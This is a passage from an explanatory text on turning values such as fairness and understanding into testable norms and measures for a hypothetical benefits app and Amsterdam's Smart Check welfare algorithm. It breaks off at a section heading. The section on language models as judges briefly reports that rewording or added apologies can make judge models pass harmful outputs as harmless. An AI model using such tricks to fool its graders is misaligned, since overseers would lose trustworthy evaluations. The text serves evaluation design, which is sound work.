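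| The app must not discourage anyone who may qualify | In doubtful cases, it shows "you may qualify" and a link to the claim form | The norm becomes stricter: only a caseworker may refuse a doubtful claim |
| People must be able to get advice without identifying themselves | The app has no login and deletes all answers at the end of the session | The norm no longer applies to claims, because the office must know whom it is paying |
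| (None) | (None) | New norm: everyone whose claim fails must receive a reason and a chance to object |

All four senses of "for the sake of" apply here. Applying only the legal conditions is a means to equal treatment. Getting more eligible people to finish the questionnaire would be a goal that contributes to it. Keeping a record of each version of the app's rules would enable the office to check that two users got the same answer, though it would not make their answers more equal. Leaving out the login removes an obstacle, since Dong and colleagues warned that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may stay away.

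Changing one part of the context can change another, as the third column shows. When the office changed the app's task from advising to deciding, it also made a wrong "no" more harmful. A user who gets bad advice can still submit a claim, but a claimant whom the app refuses has to appeal, so the norm about doubtful cases changed. The norm that the same facts must lead to the same answer did not change, because it rests on the legal conditions, which are the same for both tasks.

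The four original norms are appropriate but not sufficient. Someone who has never heard of the app gains nothing from it, so the office would also need a norm about reaching people who do not use it.

### Counts-as statements and the Glass-Box

A hierarchy is easy to present and then forget. In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) criticise value sensitive design, the tradition behind much of this work, for resisting strict formalisation and leaving values largely qualitative. They want designers to state each value explicitly for its context and make it traceable to design decisions and observable outcomes.

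*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) offers one way to do this. In an interpretation stage, people write each link between a value and a norm as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C." For the benefits app, one statement might be "asking only about the legal conditions counts as respecting privacy in the context of anonymous advice." Designers then turn each norm into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. In an observation stage, testers check these inputs and outputs by formal proof, simulation or monitoring. They do not need to see inside the system, so they can apply the same requirements to a neural network and to a simple list of rules.

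Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that decides on mortgages. Fairness could apply between the bank and the customer, between customers, or over time. For fairness between the bank and the customer, they suggest a norm that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30 percent of the customer's expected income. For fairness between customers, those in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. For privacy, customers should give the bank the same information they give the tax agency and nothing more. Under that norm, a couple expecting a baby would not have to tell the bank that they plan to work part-time.

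Aler Tubella and colleagues do not claim that these are the best norms, and writing them down makes their flaws easier to see. Suppose 21 customers in one age bracket want the same loan, with payments of $900 a month. Their monthly incomes range from $2,000 to $4,000 in steps of $100. The payments would take 22.5 percent of the highest income, so the bank must lend to that customer. It must then treat the next customer the same way because their incomes are only $100 apart, and so on down to the customer earning $2,000, for whom the payments would take 45 percent of income. Each norm seems sensible alone, but together they defeat the purpose of checking what people can afford.

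Designers also have to decide how closely the norms should fit the context. Aler Tubella and colleagues consider capping mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4 percent, the cap is a reasonable 6 percent, but when it is zero, lenders could charge no interest. A looser norm would still work after such changes but might guarantee little fairness.

Watching inputs and outputs also has a limit. A tester could confirm from outside that the benefits app has no login and gives the same answer to people with the same facts, but she would have to inspect the office's storage to confirm that the app deletes users' answers afterwards.

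### Rules with exceptions

Many norms have exceptions, and sets of norms with exceptions are hard to check by eye. SLEEC is a notation for writing such norms so that software can check them. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A rule names a trigger and a required response, and it may add a deadline and an exception. The norm about doubtful cases could look roughly like this:

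```
when QuestionnaireFinished and incomeUnclear
then ShowMayQualify within 10 seconds
unless helpRequested then ConnectToAdviser
```

The capitalised words are events, and the others are facts that the app can look up. If a user finishes the questionnaire and her income is unclear, the app must tell her within ten seconds that she may qualify. If she has asked for help, the app connects her to an adviser instead.

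Suppose a lawyer adds a rule that the app must not show "you may qualify" to anyone who has lived in the city for less than six months. A newcomer with an unclear income triggers both rules, and the app cannot obey both. This is a situational conflict, which arises only in some circumstances. In a vacuous conflict, triggering a rule always leads the app to violate some rule. For example, one rule might require the app to delete all answers when a session ends, while another requires it to keep them for an audit.

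In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) tried the notation on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. They wrote down the system's goals, including respect for the patient's consent, and their software translated these goals into SLEEC rules. A checking tool then found a situational conflict. One rule required the network to stop tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors if she switched from full to partial monitoring. Another required outdoor tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of its start. The controller could not follow both rules if she switched while she was out.

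Two software requirements experts and the sensor network's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that after such a change the network would anonymise the data and transmit them differently. They also removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

The study shows that the tool can find a real conflict between a patient's consent and a technical constraint before anyone relies on the system. It provides weaker evidence that the method protects values, because the negotiators included no patient and settled the conflict by dropping the rule that enforced the patient's choice. Anonymising the data offers some protection if privacy means secrecy, but not if it means control, since a patient who refused outdoor tracking is still tracked. Silva Junior and colleagues call their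 evaluation preliminary and plan larger studies.

Their model also shows why someone should read the rules as well as run the checker. One goal is described as restricting monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised, but the formula beside it forbids unauthorised sensors only when the patient's consent status is "full." On its own, the formula puts no limit on monitoring a patient who has given partial consent. Other rules in the model may close this gap, but a search for conflicts would not reveal it, because a rule that is too weak does not conflict with other rules.

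Designers must also decide how to treat conduct that no rule mentions. Sileno and Zurek distinguish a permissive default, under which anything not forbidden is acceptable, from a restrictive one, under which only conduct the norms explicitly permit or require is acceptable. Suppose an update made the benefits app recommend a payday lender to users who do not qualify for any benefits. If no rule mentioned lenders, the app would pass under the permissive default and fail under the restrictive one.

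### Does context let an office call anything fair?

Suppose the office adopts the stricter checks for one neighbourhood after all and writes in its hierarchy that "strict checks in high-fraud areas count as fair in the context of fraud prevension." The sentence has the right form, so a critic might conclude that if fairness depends on context, an office can call any conduct fair by describing the context to suit itself.

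Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, give grounds for a reply. People can make a vague word like "justice" precise in several ways, but not in any way they like. Someone who defines "just" as "hot" has changed the subject. Two definitions are conceptions of the same value only if they serve the same function, and the best conception for a context is the one that serves that function best there. One function of fairness in deciding claims is plausibly to give applicants reasons they could accept even when they lose, and "Your neighbours cheat more than average" is a poor reason to give an honest applicant.

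This reply excludes absurd definitions more easily than convenient ones. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's example is control over autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow assumes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she has direct control over it, meaning that she can causally influence the system. On that conception, arguably nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Johannes Himmelreich instead counts a person as in control if she can give an order with which the outcome would occur and without which it would not. On his conception, designers can build an autonomous weapon so that someone is responsible for what it does. Both conceptions aim to assign responsibility, and a manufacturer would have an obvious motive to prefer Himmelreich's.

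The function of a value also has to be clear before anyone can use it as a standard. Van de Poel (2025) argues in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* that broad concepts such as freedom and control serve too many functions for anyone to redesign them deliberately. A concept with a definite function in a particular setting is more manageable. The office should therefore try to define fair advice about benefits rather than fairness in general.

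Designers can also avoid treating every stated preference as a value, as Van de Poel advised. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly warns that arbitrary goals and social pressures could otherwise be mistaken for values.

The most practical safeguard is to make the office state its reasons. Aizenberg and van den Hoven value the hierarchy because it lets people trace each design choice back to the norms and values behind it and dispute a particular link. If the office says that a high rate of fraud justifies stricter checks, a critic can ask whether it checks a wealthy district with the same rate just as strictly. If it does not, the fraud rate was not its real reason. Honest people may still disagree about the norms that survive this criticism.

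### Reusing norms in a new setting

The opposite danger is that people apply a norm in a setting where it no longer makes sense. Van de Poel describes the case of NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. One patient, Kathryn, could not get opioids because she had a high score, probably due to medicine prescribed for her pets. A prescription in someone's name usually counts as evidence of what that person takes, but not when the medicine is for a pet.

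Aizenberg and van den Hoven quote a complaint by Selbst and colleagues that most technical work on fairness considers a model with its inputs and outputs and leaves out everything around them. It would be easy to misuse the norms from the mortgage example by ignoring context in the same way. Asking only for information that the tax agency already has may protect a bank's customers, but some of the poorest users of a benefits app may have no tax record, and an app that gives anonymous advice should not ask for one.

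Writing new norms for every system avoids this mistake, but it takes expertise that a small office may not have, and two teams may produce quite different norms. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022) proposes a reusable hierarchy that still takes context into account. In its Responsible AI Norms (RAIN) framework, each norm links a value and a group of stakeholders to a feature of the system or its setting, such as "personal data" or "vulnerable end users." A norm applies only if its features are present. Assessors therefore begin by listing the system's features, which is easier than debating privacy from scratch.

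Experts build the hierarchy in two stages. They first break down a policy document, such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, into values, stakeholders, features and the problems that connect them. They then check every combination of value, stakeholder and feature for problems the document missed. With eight values, five stakeholder groups and ten features, there are 400 combinations to check, but later users can draw on the results.

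Brännström and colleagues imagine a public buyer assessing a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. The system serves vulnerable users, handles personal data, processes recordings remotely and controls a stove. It does well on national safety standards, but the assessors find that it sends recordings elsewhere for processing only because the company wants marketing data. Each value receives the worst score of any norm under it, so a company cannot make up for a serious failure by doing minor things well. The system therefore fails on privacy, and the buyer rejects it. The developer could fix the problem by processing the recordings in the home, an ordinary engineering task.

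If the benefits office borrowed this home-care hierarchy for its app, the norms about personal data and vulnerable users would apply and those about stoves would not, which is a good answer to the worry about careless reuse. However, the hierarchy might have no feature for "advice about legal rights." Unless experts went through the combinations again with that feature added, no norm would cover telling people not to claim money they were owed, and an app that did this could still pass its tests. Brännström and colleagues say that a hierarchy covers a new area only if adding the area's features would change nothing in it, but people have to think of those features first. The researchers had not yet tested the framework in the field when they published it.

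## Choosing a measure and a pass mark

Once the benefits app decides claims, the office must give a reason to everyone whose claim fails. A reason that nobody can follow is of little use, so suppose the office also adopts the norm that refused applicants must be able to understand why. To test this norm, the office needs a measure of understanding and a pass mark.

### Four levels from concept to measurement

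Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators face a problem social scientists have long had with ideas such as democracy, which nobody can measure directly and whose meaning people dispute. They adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things people can observe. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as a questionnaire, a grading guide and a formula for combining the grades. The measurements are the scores.

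For the refusal norm, the background concept is understanding in all its senses. An editor might think an applicant understands a letter if she can follow every sentence. A lawyer might ask whether the applicant knows enough to write an objection. Some officials might say she understands the decision only when she accepts it, which would count every disagreement as a misunderstanding.

The office has to choose among these meanings. It might say that an applicant understands a refusal if, with the letter in front of her, she can name the condition she failed, identify the fact about her that the office relied on, and say how to object if that fact is wrong. Wallach and colleagues call such observable variables indicators. The definition must also state how the indicators combine. The office decides that an applicant must do all three, because someone who cannot say how to object has no way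 to correct a mistake.

The instrument could be a short interview in which a researcher asks refused applicants one open question for each indicator. A grader then marks the answers using a guide with examples of right and wrong ones. The office picks interviewees at random from everyone refused in the past month, including people who speak another language at home.

Suppose the researcher interviews 200 people. Of these, 184 can name the condition, 170 can identify the fact, and 150 know what to do next. Only 138 manage all three, so the measurement is 69 percent.

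### What a tester loses by skipping the definition

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. A tester at the benefits office could easily do the same by running the letters through the Flesch reading-ease formula, which gives higher scores, meaning easier reading, to text with short sentences and short words. "Your claim has failed. You do not meet the rules" scores about 117. "We refused your claim because your income in March was above the limit for a household of two" scores about 76. The letter that explains nothing therefore gets the better score. A tester who had written the definition first would have seen that the formula covers none of the three indicators.

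Without a definition, the people who supply the data have to make up their own. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used benchmarks, or standard tests, for stereotyping by language models. Crowdworkers supplied the data for both, with only a broad idea of what a stereotype is to guide them. As Wallach and colleagues point out, the workers could then disagree about whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype, and a model's score doesn't show which view it reflects.

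A written definition also lets more people take part. A debt counsellor might object that the office's definition ignores the deadline for appeals, but she would probably have little to say about a script that counts syllables. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites a case where such an objection could have helped. Measures of toxic language had neglected dialect and cultural context, and they flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

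### Reliability

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes the reliability of a measure from its validity. A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, even at different times, so a tester can ask whether the answer would be the same next month if nothing relevant had changed. The paper mentions a respected New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

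Their example from the British benefit Universal Credit is closer to the office's work. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period, which began when she submitted her claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and her benefit would fall. The developers could have found the problem by moving the start date for the same claimant and checking whether her calculated income changed.

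Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between graders, which they consider less relevant to quantitative models. It matters for the refusal interviews, though, and a simple percentage can overstate it. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers, each passes 90 of them, and they give the same mark to 90. Marking at random with the same pass rates, they would have agreed on about 82. They therefore agreed on only 8 more answers than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. That fraction, 0.44, is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each grader failed ten answers, but only five answers were failed by both, so the guide probably needs clearer examples.

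### Seven questions about validity

The readability formula is reliable, since it always gives the same letter the same score, but it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds, listed in the table as questions for a tester.

| Kind of validity | Question for the tester | Example from the refusal interviews |
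|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A score of 99 percent would be suspicious if hundreds of people phoned to ask what their letter meant |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | The questions should cover the condition, the fact and the next step |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? | Debt counsellors who speak to the same applicants should reach similar conclusions |
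| Discriminant | Could it be measuring something else? | The results should not mainly reflect how confident people are on the phone |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | People who pass should send fewer objections that miss the point |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already have good reason to believe? | Letters that give a specific reason should do better than generic ones |
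| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Staff might write letters for the three questions and drop other useful advice |

Content validity depends partly on how a measure combines its parts. The 200 applicants gave 504 correct answers out of 600, so a tester who averaged the questions would report 84 percent. That arithmetic is right, but the office's definition counts only applicants who answered all three questions correctly, which gives 69 percent.

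A measure can look plausible and still fail the harder checks. Some American hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex health problems. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated cost as a sign of need, since sick people usually cost more. Jacobs and Wallach report a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such system were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them for the same needs. As a result, Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. The software was partly measuring access to care, and comparing its scores with patients' health exposed the mistake.

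Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. It counts arrests instead of crimes. Its scores would probably match those of other tools that count arrests, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, a second readability formula would probably agree with the first about the office's letters.

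None of these questions has a score at which a measure becomes valid. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues acknowledge there is no definitive answer to how much is enough. They ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake. A measure used to decide whether the office may keep using software to refuse claims therefore needs more evidence than one used to help an editor improve a leaflet.

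### How language-model benchmarks measure up

The office could save work by using a published test, but many published tests have not been through these checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then examined how each benchmark defined and measured its subject.

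Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks used a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

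A contested definition can be acceptable, since nobody could write an uncontested one for fairness. Bean and colleagues mainly ask authors to state which meaning they have chosen. Having no definition, or no evidence that the test works, is harder to excuse. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when a second expert rechecked 46 of the articles, the two experts agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to kappa). The review also leaves out tests that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

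A benchmark can become popular despite poor validation. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which has become an accepted standard for measuring toxic language despite known biases. It relies on an outside service, Perspective API, to score the text, and that service was due to close when they wrote. An office that had built its test on this benchmark would no longer be able to run the test and would still have to defend its old results.

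### Four kinds of pass mark

Even if the 69 percent figure is valid, whether the letters are good enough depends on what the office compares it with. If a law requires every refusal letter to state a reason, and all 200 letters do, they meet that requirement. They were also understood more often than letters written by caseworkers, which 110 of 200 applicants (55 percent) understood in the same interviews a year earlier. But understanding of the app's letters differed between groups. Of the 150 recipients who speak the local language at home, 112 (75 percent) understood them, compared with 26 of the other 50 (52 percent).

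| Pass mark | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | Every letter states a reason | 200 of 200 | Pass |
| Fixed floor | At least 80 percent of applicants understand | 69 percent | Fail |
| Improvement on the human process | More applicants understand than the 55 percent who understood caseworkers' letters | 69 percent | Pass |
| Equality between groups | The lower group's rate is at least four-fifths of the higher group's | 52 percent against 75 percent, a ratio of 0.70 | Fail |

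A legal limit has the authority of the legislature behind it, and the office has to meet it anyway. But laws often set only a minimum, or require something without giving a number. Here the law requires the letter to give a reason, but the applicant may not understand it.

A fixed floor protects applicants however badly the office did in the past, but the number is hard to justify. A floor of 80 percent would let the office leave one refused applicant in five without a usable explanation, while a floor of 100 percent would fail any letter that a single person misread. The office could defend a figure by citing how much an uncorrected mistake harms a family and what other help the office offers, such as a phone line.

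Comparing the app with caseworkers avoids rejecting an imperfect system that is better than what people have now. Amsterdam made such a comparison in its Smart Check pilot. The comparison is fair only if the office measures both processes in the same way and on similar applicants. In this example the improvement is 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 23, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the caseworkers' letters were terrible, the app would also pass with letters that were only slightly better.

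Almost half of the applicants who speak another language at home did not understand their refusal, a problem that shows up under the equality standard but not in the average. However, the office could meet the equality standard by making its letters worse for everyone else. If 52 percent of both groups understood, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but fewer people would know why they had lost their claim. An equality standard therefore works better together with a floor.

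Statistics can show what each pass mark would allow, but choosing between them is a value judgement. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar argument about definitions of fairness. When experts argue about values in mathematical terms, the people most affected find it harder to join in. The office should therefore explain its choice in ordinary language. It should also fix the pass mark before it sees any results, as in a preregistered study.

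### The four-fifths rule and sampling error

The four-fifths rule comes from American employment law, where federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The National Law Review notes that the guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

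Suppose an employer's software selects 48 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another. The ratio is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, so the employer just passes. If the software had selected one fewer applicant from the first group, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the employer would have failed. Because one applicant can change the result, it is weak evidence of how the software will treat future applicants.

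A 95 percent interval shows how weak it is. Statisticians calculate such intervals so that, over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 contain the true value. For a ratio of two rates, the usual method works with logarithms. The standard error of the logarithm here is

√(0.52/48 + 0.40/60) ≈ 0.132.

Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 1.30. Dividing and multiplying 0.80 by that factor gives the ends of the interval, about 0.62 and 1.04. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the factor falls to about 1.09 and the interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.87.

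With 100 applicants in each group, the tester can report an observed ratio of 0.80, but she cannot conclude that the software generally meets the four-fifths rule, because the true ratio could be well below 0.80. She also cannot conclude that it favours one group, because the interval includes 1.0, the ratio when rates are equal. A vendor who reported "no significant difference" would be correct, but the sample is too small for that to be reassuring.

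With 1,000 in each group, the interval excludes 1.0, so she can say that the software selects the two groups at different rates, but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. Even if the true ratio were 0.85, she would need roughly 1,700 applicants in each group before the whole interval would typically lie above 0.80. The office therefore has to decide who bears the risk of an uncertain result. It could require the whole interval to be above the mark, which protects applicants but may reject good software, or it could fail the software only if the whole interval is below the mark.

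The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If an office approves 98 percent of claims from one group and 96 percent from another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which is close to parity, but the office refuses the second group's claims twice as often. For a system that rarely refuses anyone, comparing refusal rates is usually more informative.

The legal status of the rule is changing. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was scheduled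 for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their results, because they can still be liable for neutral policies that fall harder on a protected group after the guidelines are gone.

The calculation does not depend on the guidelines, since adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method and not a legal theory, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. But an office that used 0.80 only because an American agency did would now need its own reason for using that figure.

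### Norms that need a reader

Some norms lose too much when a tester turns them into a number. Jacobs and Wallach cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who describes four understandings of equal opportunity, and they think comparing rates between groups could capture at most one or two of them. A norm that the office must take objections seriously has the same problem. The share of objections that succeed is easy to calculate, but a low share could mean that the office ignores objections or that it makes few mistakes.

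A better test would have two experienced reviewers read a random sample of case files. They could look for signs that the caseworker had addressed the applicant's argument, checked the disputed fact and been free to overrule the software. They would grade each file using a written guide and briefly explain the grade. To pass, the sample could have to contain no case in which the caseworker simply repeated the software's answer. A sample of 50 files could still pass by chance. If caseworkers did this in 5 percent of all cases, a random sample of that size would miss it about 8 percent of the time.

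Document review is enough for norms about whether something exists. A tester can check whether a statute allows the office to use a particular kind of data, whether a named official approved the software, and whether the contract lets outsiders inspect it. These checks take little effort and usually give clear results. They are less useful for norms about conduct, because an office may have a good policy on objections but not follow it, and the tester would have to read the case files to find out.

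### Language models as judges

Reading case files and letters takes time, so the office may want a language model to do the grading. This is already common in AI research, and 17.1 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a model for at least some of the scoring.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted these judges before checking them properly. The studies it reviews found that a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two answers. Judges also tend to be swayed by length and to favour text from their own family of models. They often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and they confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

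Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its grades correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the human grades may be unsound and the two sets of grades may not measure the same thing. For example, the human graders for SummEval, a popular collection of graded summaries, compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5, using a written definition of fluency. Of three later studies that tested model judges on SummEval, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used its own. The studies also used different scales, including one from 1 to 100.

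Superficial features can mislead a judge too. In one study that Chehbouni and colleagues cite, small changes in wording led models to misclassify up to 100 percent of harmful outputs as harmless. In another, adding an apology could make an unsafe text seem safe. This is a particular worry for refusal letters, which often begin with "We are sorry." Newer models may be harder to fool, but the office can test the one it plans to use by adding apologies and padding to letters that explain nothing and checking whether the grades rise.

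The office should also compare the judge with careful human graders, checking its accuracy on good and bad letters separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 letters are good and 100 are bad. The judge passes 855 of the good letters and 40 of the bad ones. Its pass rate of 89.5 percent is close to the true 90 percent, and it agrees with the human graders on 91.5 percent of the letters. Yet it misses 40 percent of the bad letters, which are the ones the office most needs to find. A human reviewer could still usefully start with the 105 letters the judge failed, 60 of which are bad, as long as she also reads a sample of those it passed.

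On contested questions, such as whether a letter is respectful, a single grade can hide disagreement. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that model judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. If half of the human readers find a letter insulting, the office should know that, and an average grade would not show it. A model may be able to check whether a letter names the condition, the fact and the next step. But the office defines understanding by what applicants can do after reading the letter, so it would still have to interview some of them.

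## Testing for fairness

When the benefits office tested its refusal letters, it compared the share of applicants in each group who understood them. Software that flags claims for investigation is harder to compare across groups because there are several possible measures. A tester could compare the share of each group that the software flags, the share it flags wrongly, or the share it flags among people who had done nothing wrong. The same software can look biased against one group by one measure and against a different group by another. This happened with Smart Check, Amsterdam's pilot program for welfare applications. The city chose its measure deliberately, tested the program before and during live use, and let journalists examine the results.

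### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. An algorithm called Smart Check was supposed to take over this first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the methods of an investigation by journalists, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

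Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of the investigations into welfare applications found no wrongdoing. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features of an application, including whether the person had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine," which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

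The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. City staff had written these labels, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the model could learn to do the same through features that correlate with nationality, even though it never saw their nationality. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, shows how skewed such records can be. Staff at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin.

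### Four measures from one table

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people by what the software did and what it should have done. A true positive is someone the software flagged who needed investigating, and a false positive is someone it flagged who did not. A false negative is someone it should have flagged but missed, and a true negative is someone it rightly left alone. Lighthouse Reports obtained these tables from the city for several groups. Its percentages for the first version of the model imply the following numbers per 1,000 applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

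| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 209 | 354 |
| False positives | 137 | 177 |
| False negatives | 261 | 243 |
| True negatives | 393 | 226 |

Lighthouse Reports calculates four measures of fairness from the matrices.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (True positives + false positives) / everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
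| Share wrong among the flagged | False positives / (true positives + false positives) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | False positives / everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | False positives / (false positives + true negatives) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures. The model flagged a larger share of them, and it wrongly flagged a larger share both of the whole group and of those with nothing to investigate. Dutch applicants did worse on the remaining measure, the false discovery rate, because a larger share of their flags were mistakes. Precision, the share of flags that are right, was about 60 percent for Dutch applicants and 67 percent for the others.

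Of the four measures, only the share flagged does not depend on the labels. Suppose that 35 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants who were "correctly" flagged had done nothing wrong, and that prejudiced caseworkers had mislabeled them. There would then be 212 false positives, and the false positive rate would rise from 44 to 48 percent. A tester who trusted the labels would underestimate the harm to non-Dutch applicants.

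### Why Amsterdam chose the false positive share

The city decided that the false positive share should be equal across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Some people would disagree, since an equal false discovery rate lets investigators take a flag equally seriously whichever group the person belongs to.

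The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flagged and count the mistakes. For the false positive rate, it also needs to know how many unflagged people had committed no violation, and normally nobody investigates them. Weerts explains that the ideal solution is to investigate a random sample, but the Dutch data professionals she interviewed found this hard to arrange. Inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. The sample must also be large if violations are rare. If 3 percent of cases involve violations, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 15.

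The false positive share divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the whole group, including people who did need investigating. Whether this weakness matters depends on the base rate, the share of each group whose applications warranted investigation. The base rate can be calculated from the table of measures. Among Dutch applicants, the people wrongly flagged were 13.70 percent of the whole group and 25.86 percent of those with nothing to investigate. Those with nothing to investigate were therefore 13.70 / 25.86, or about 53 percent, of the group, so the base rate is about 47 percent. For non-Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40 percent, so the base rate is about 60 percent.

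Suppose the city had met its goal of bringing the false positive share down to 13.7 percent in both groups. Of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 137 would be wrongly flagged. In the Dutch group, 530 of the 1,000 have nothing to investigate, so each of them would have about a 26 percent chance of a wrongful flag. In the non-Dutch group, only 403 have nothing to investigate, so the chance would be 34 percent. The model would pass the city's test, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still run a greater risk than an honest Dutch one.

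Whether the city chose the wrong measure depends on its norm. Truong and colleagues spell out such a norm by asking what the harm or benefit is, which differences between people should not affect it, and which differences can justify unequal treatment. Here the harm is an investigation, nationality should not affect anyone's risk of it, and having something to investigate can justify a higher risk. On that reading, people with nothing to investigate should face the same risk whatever their nationality, and the false positive rate measures that risk. The false positive share is appropriate if the city thinks of wrongful investigations as a burden on a whole community, for instance because they make its members afraid to apply. An individual applicant who has done nothing wrong has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

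These base rates describe the files in the city's data, not foreigners in Amsterdam as a whole. More than half of the training files carried the label "investigation-worthy," while caseworkers in ordinary work flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. If staff had labelled foreigners' files more harshly than others, that would explain some of the gap between 47 and 60 percent.

### The first test and the reweighting

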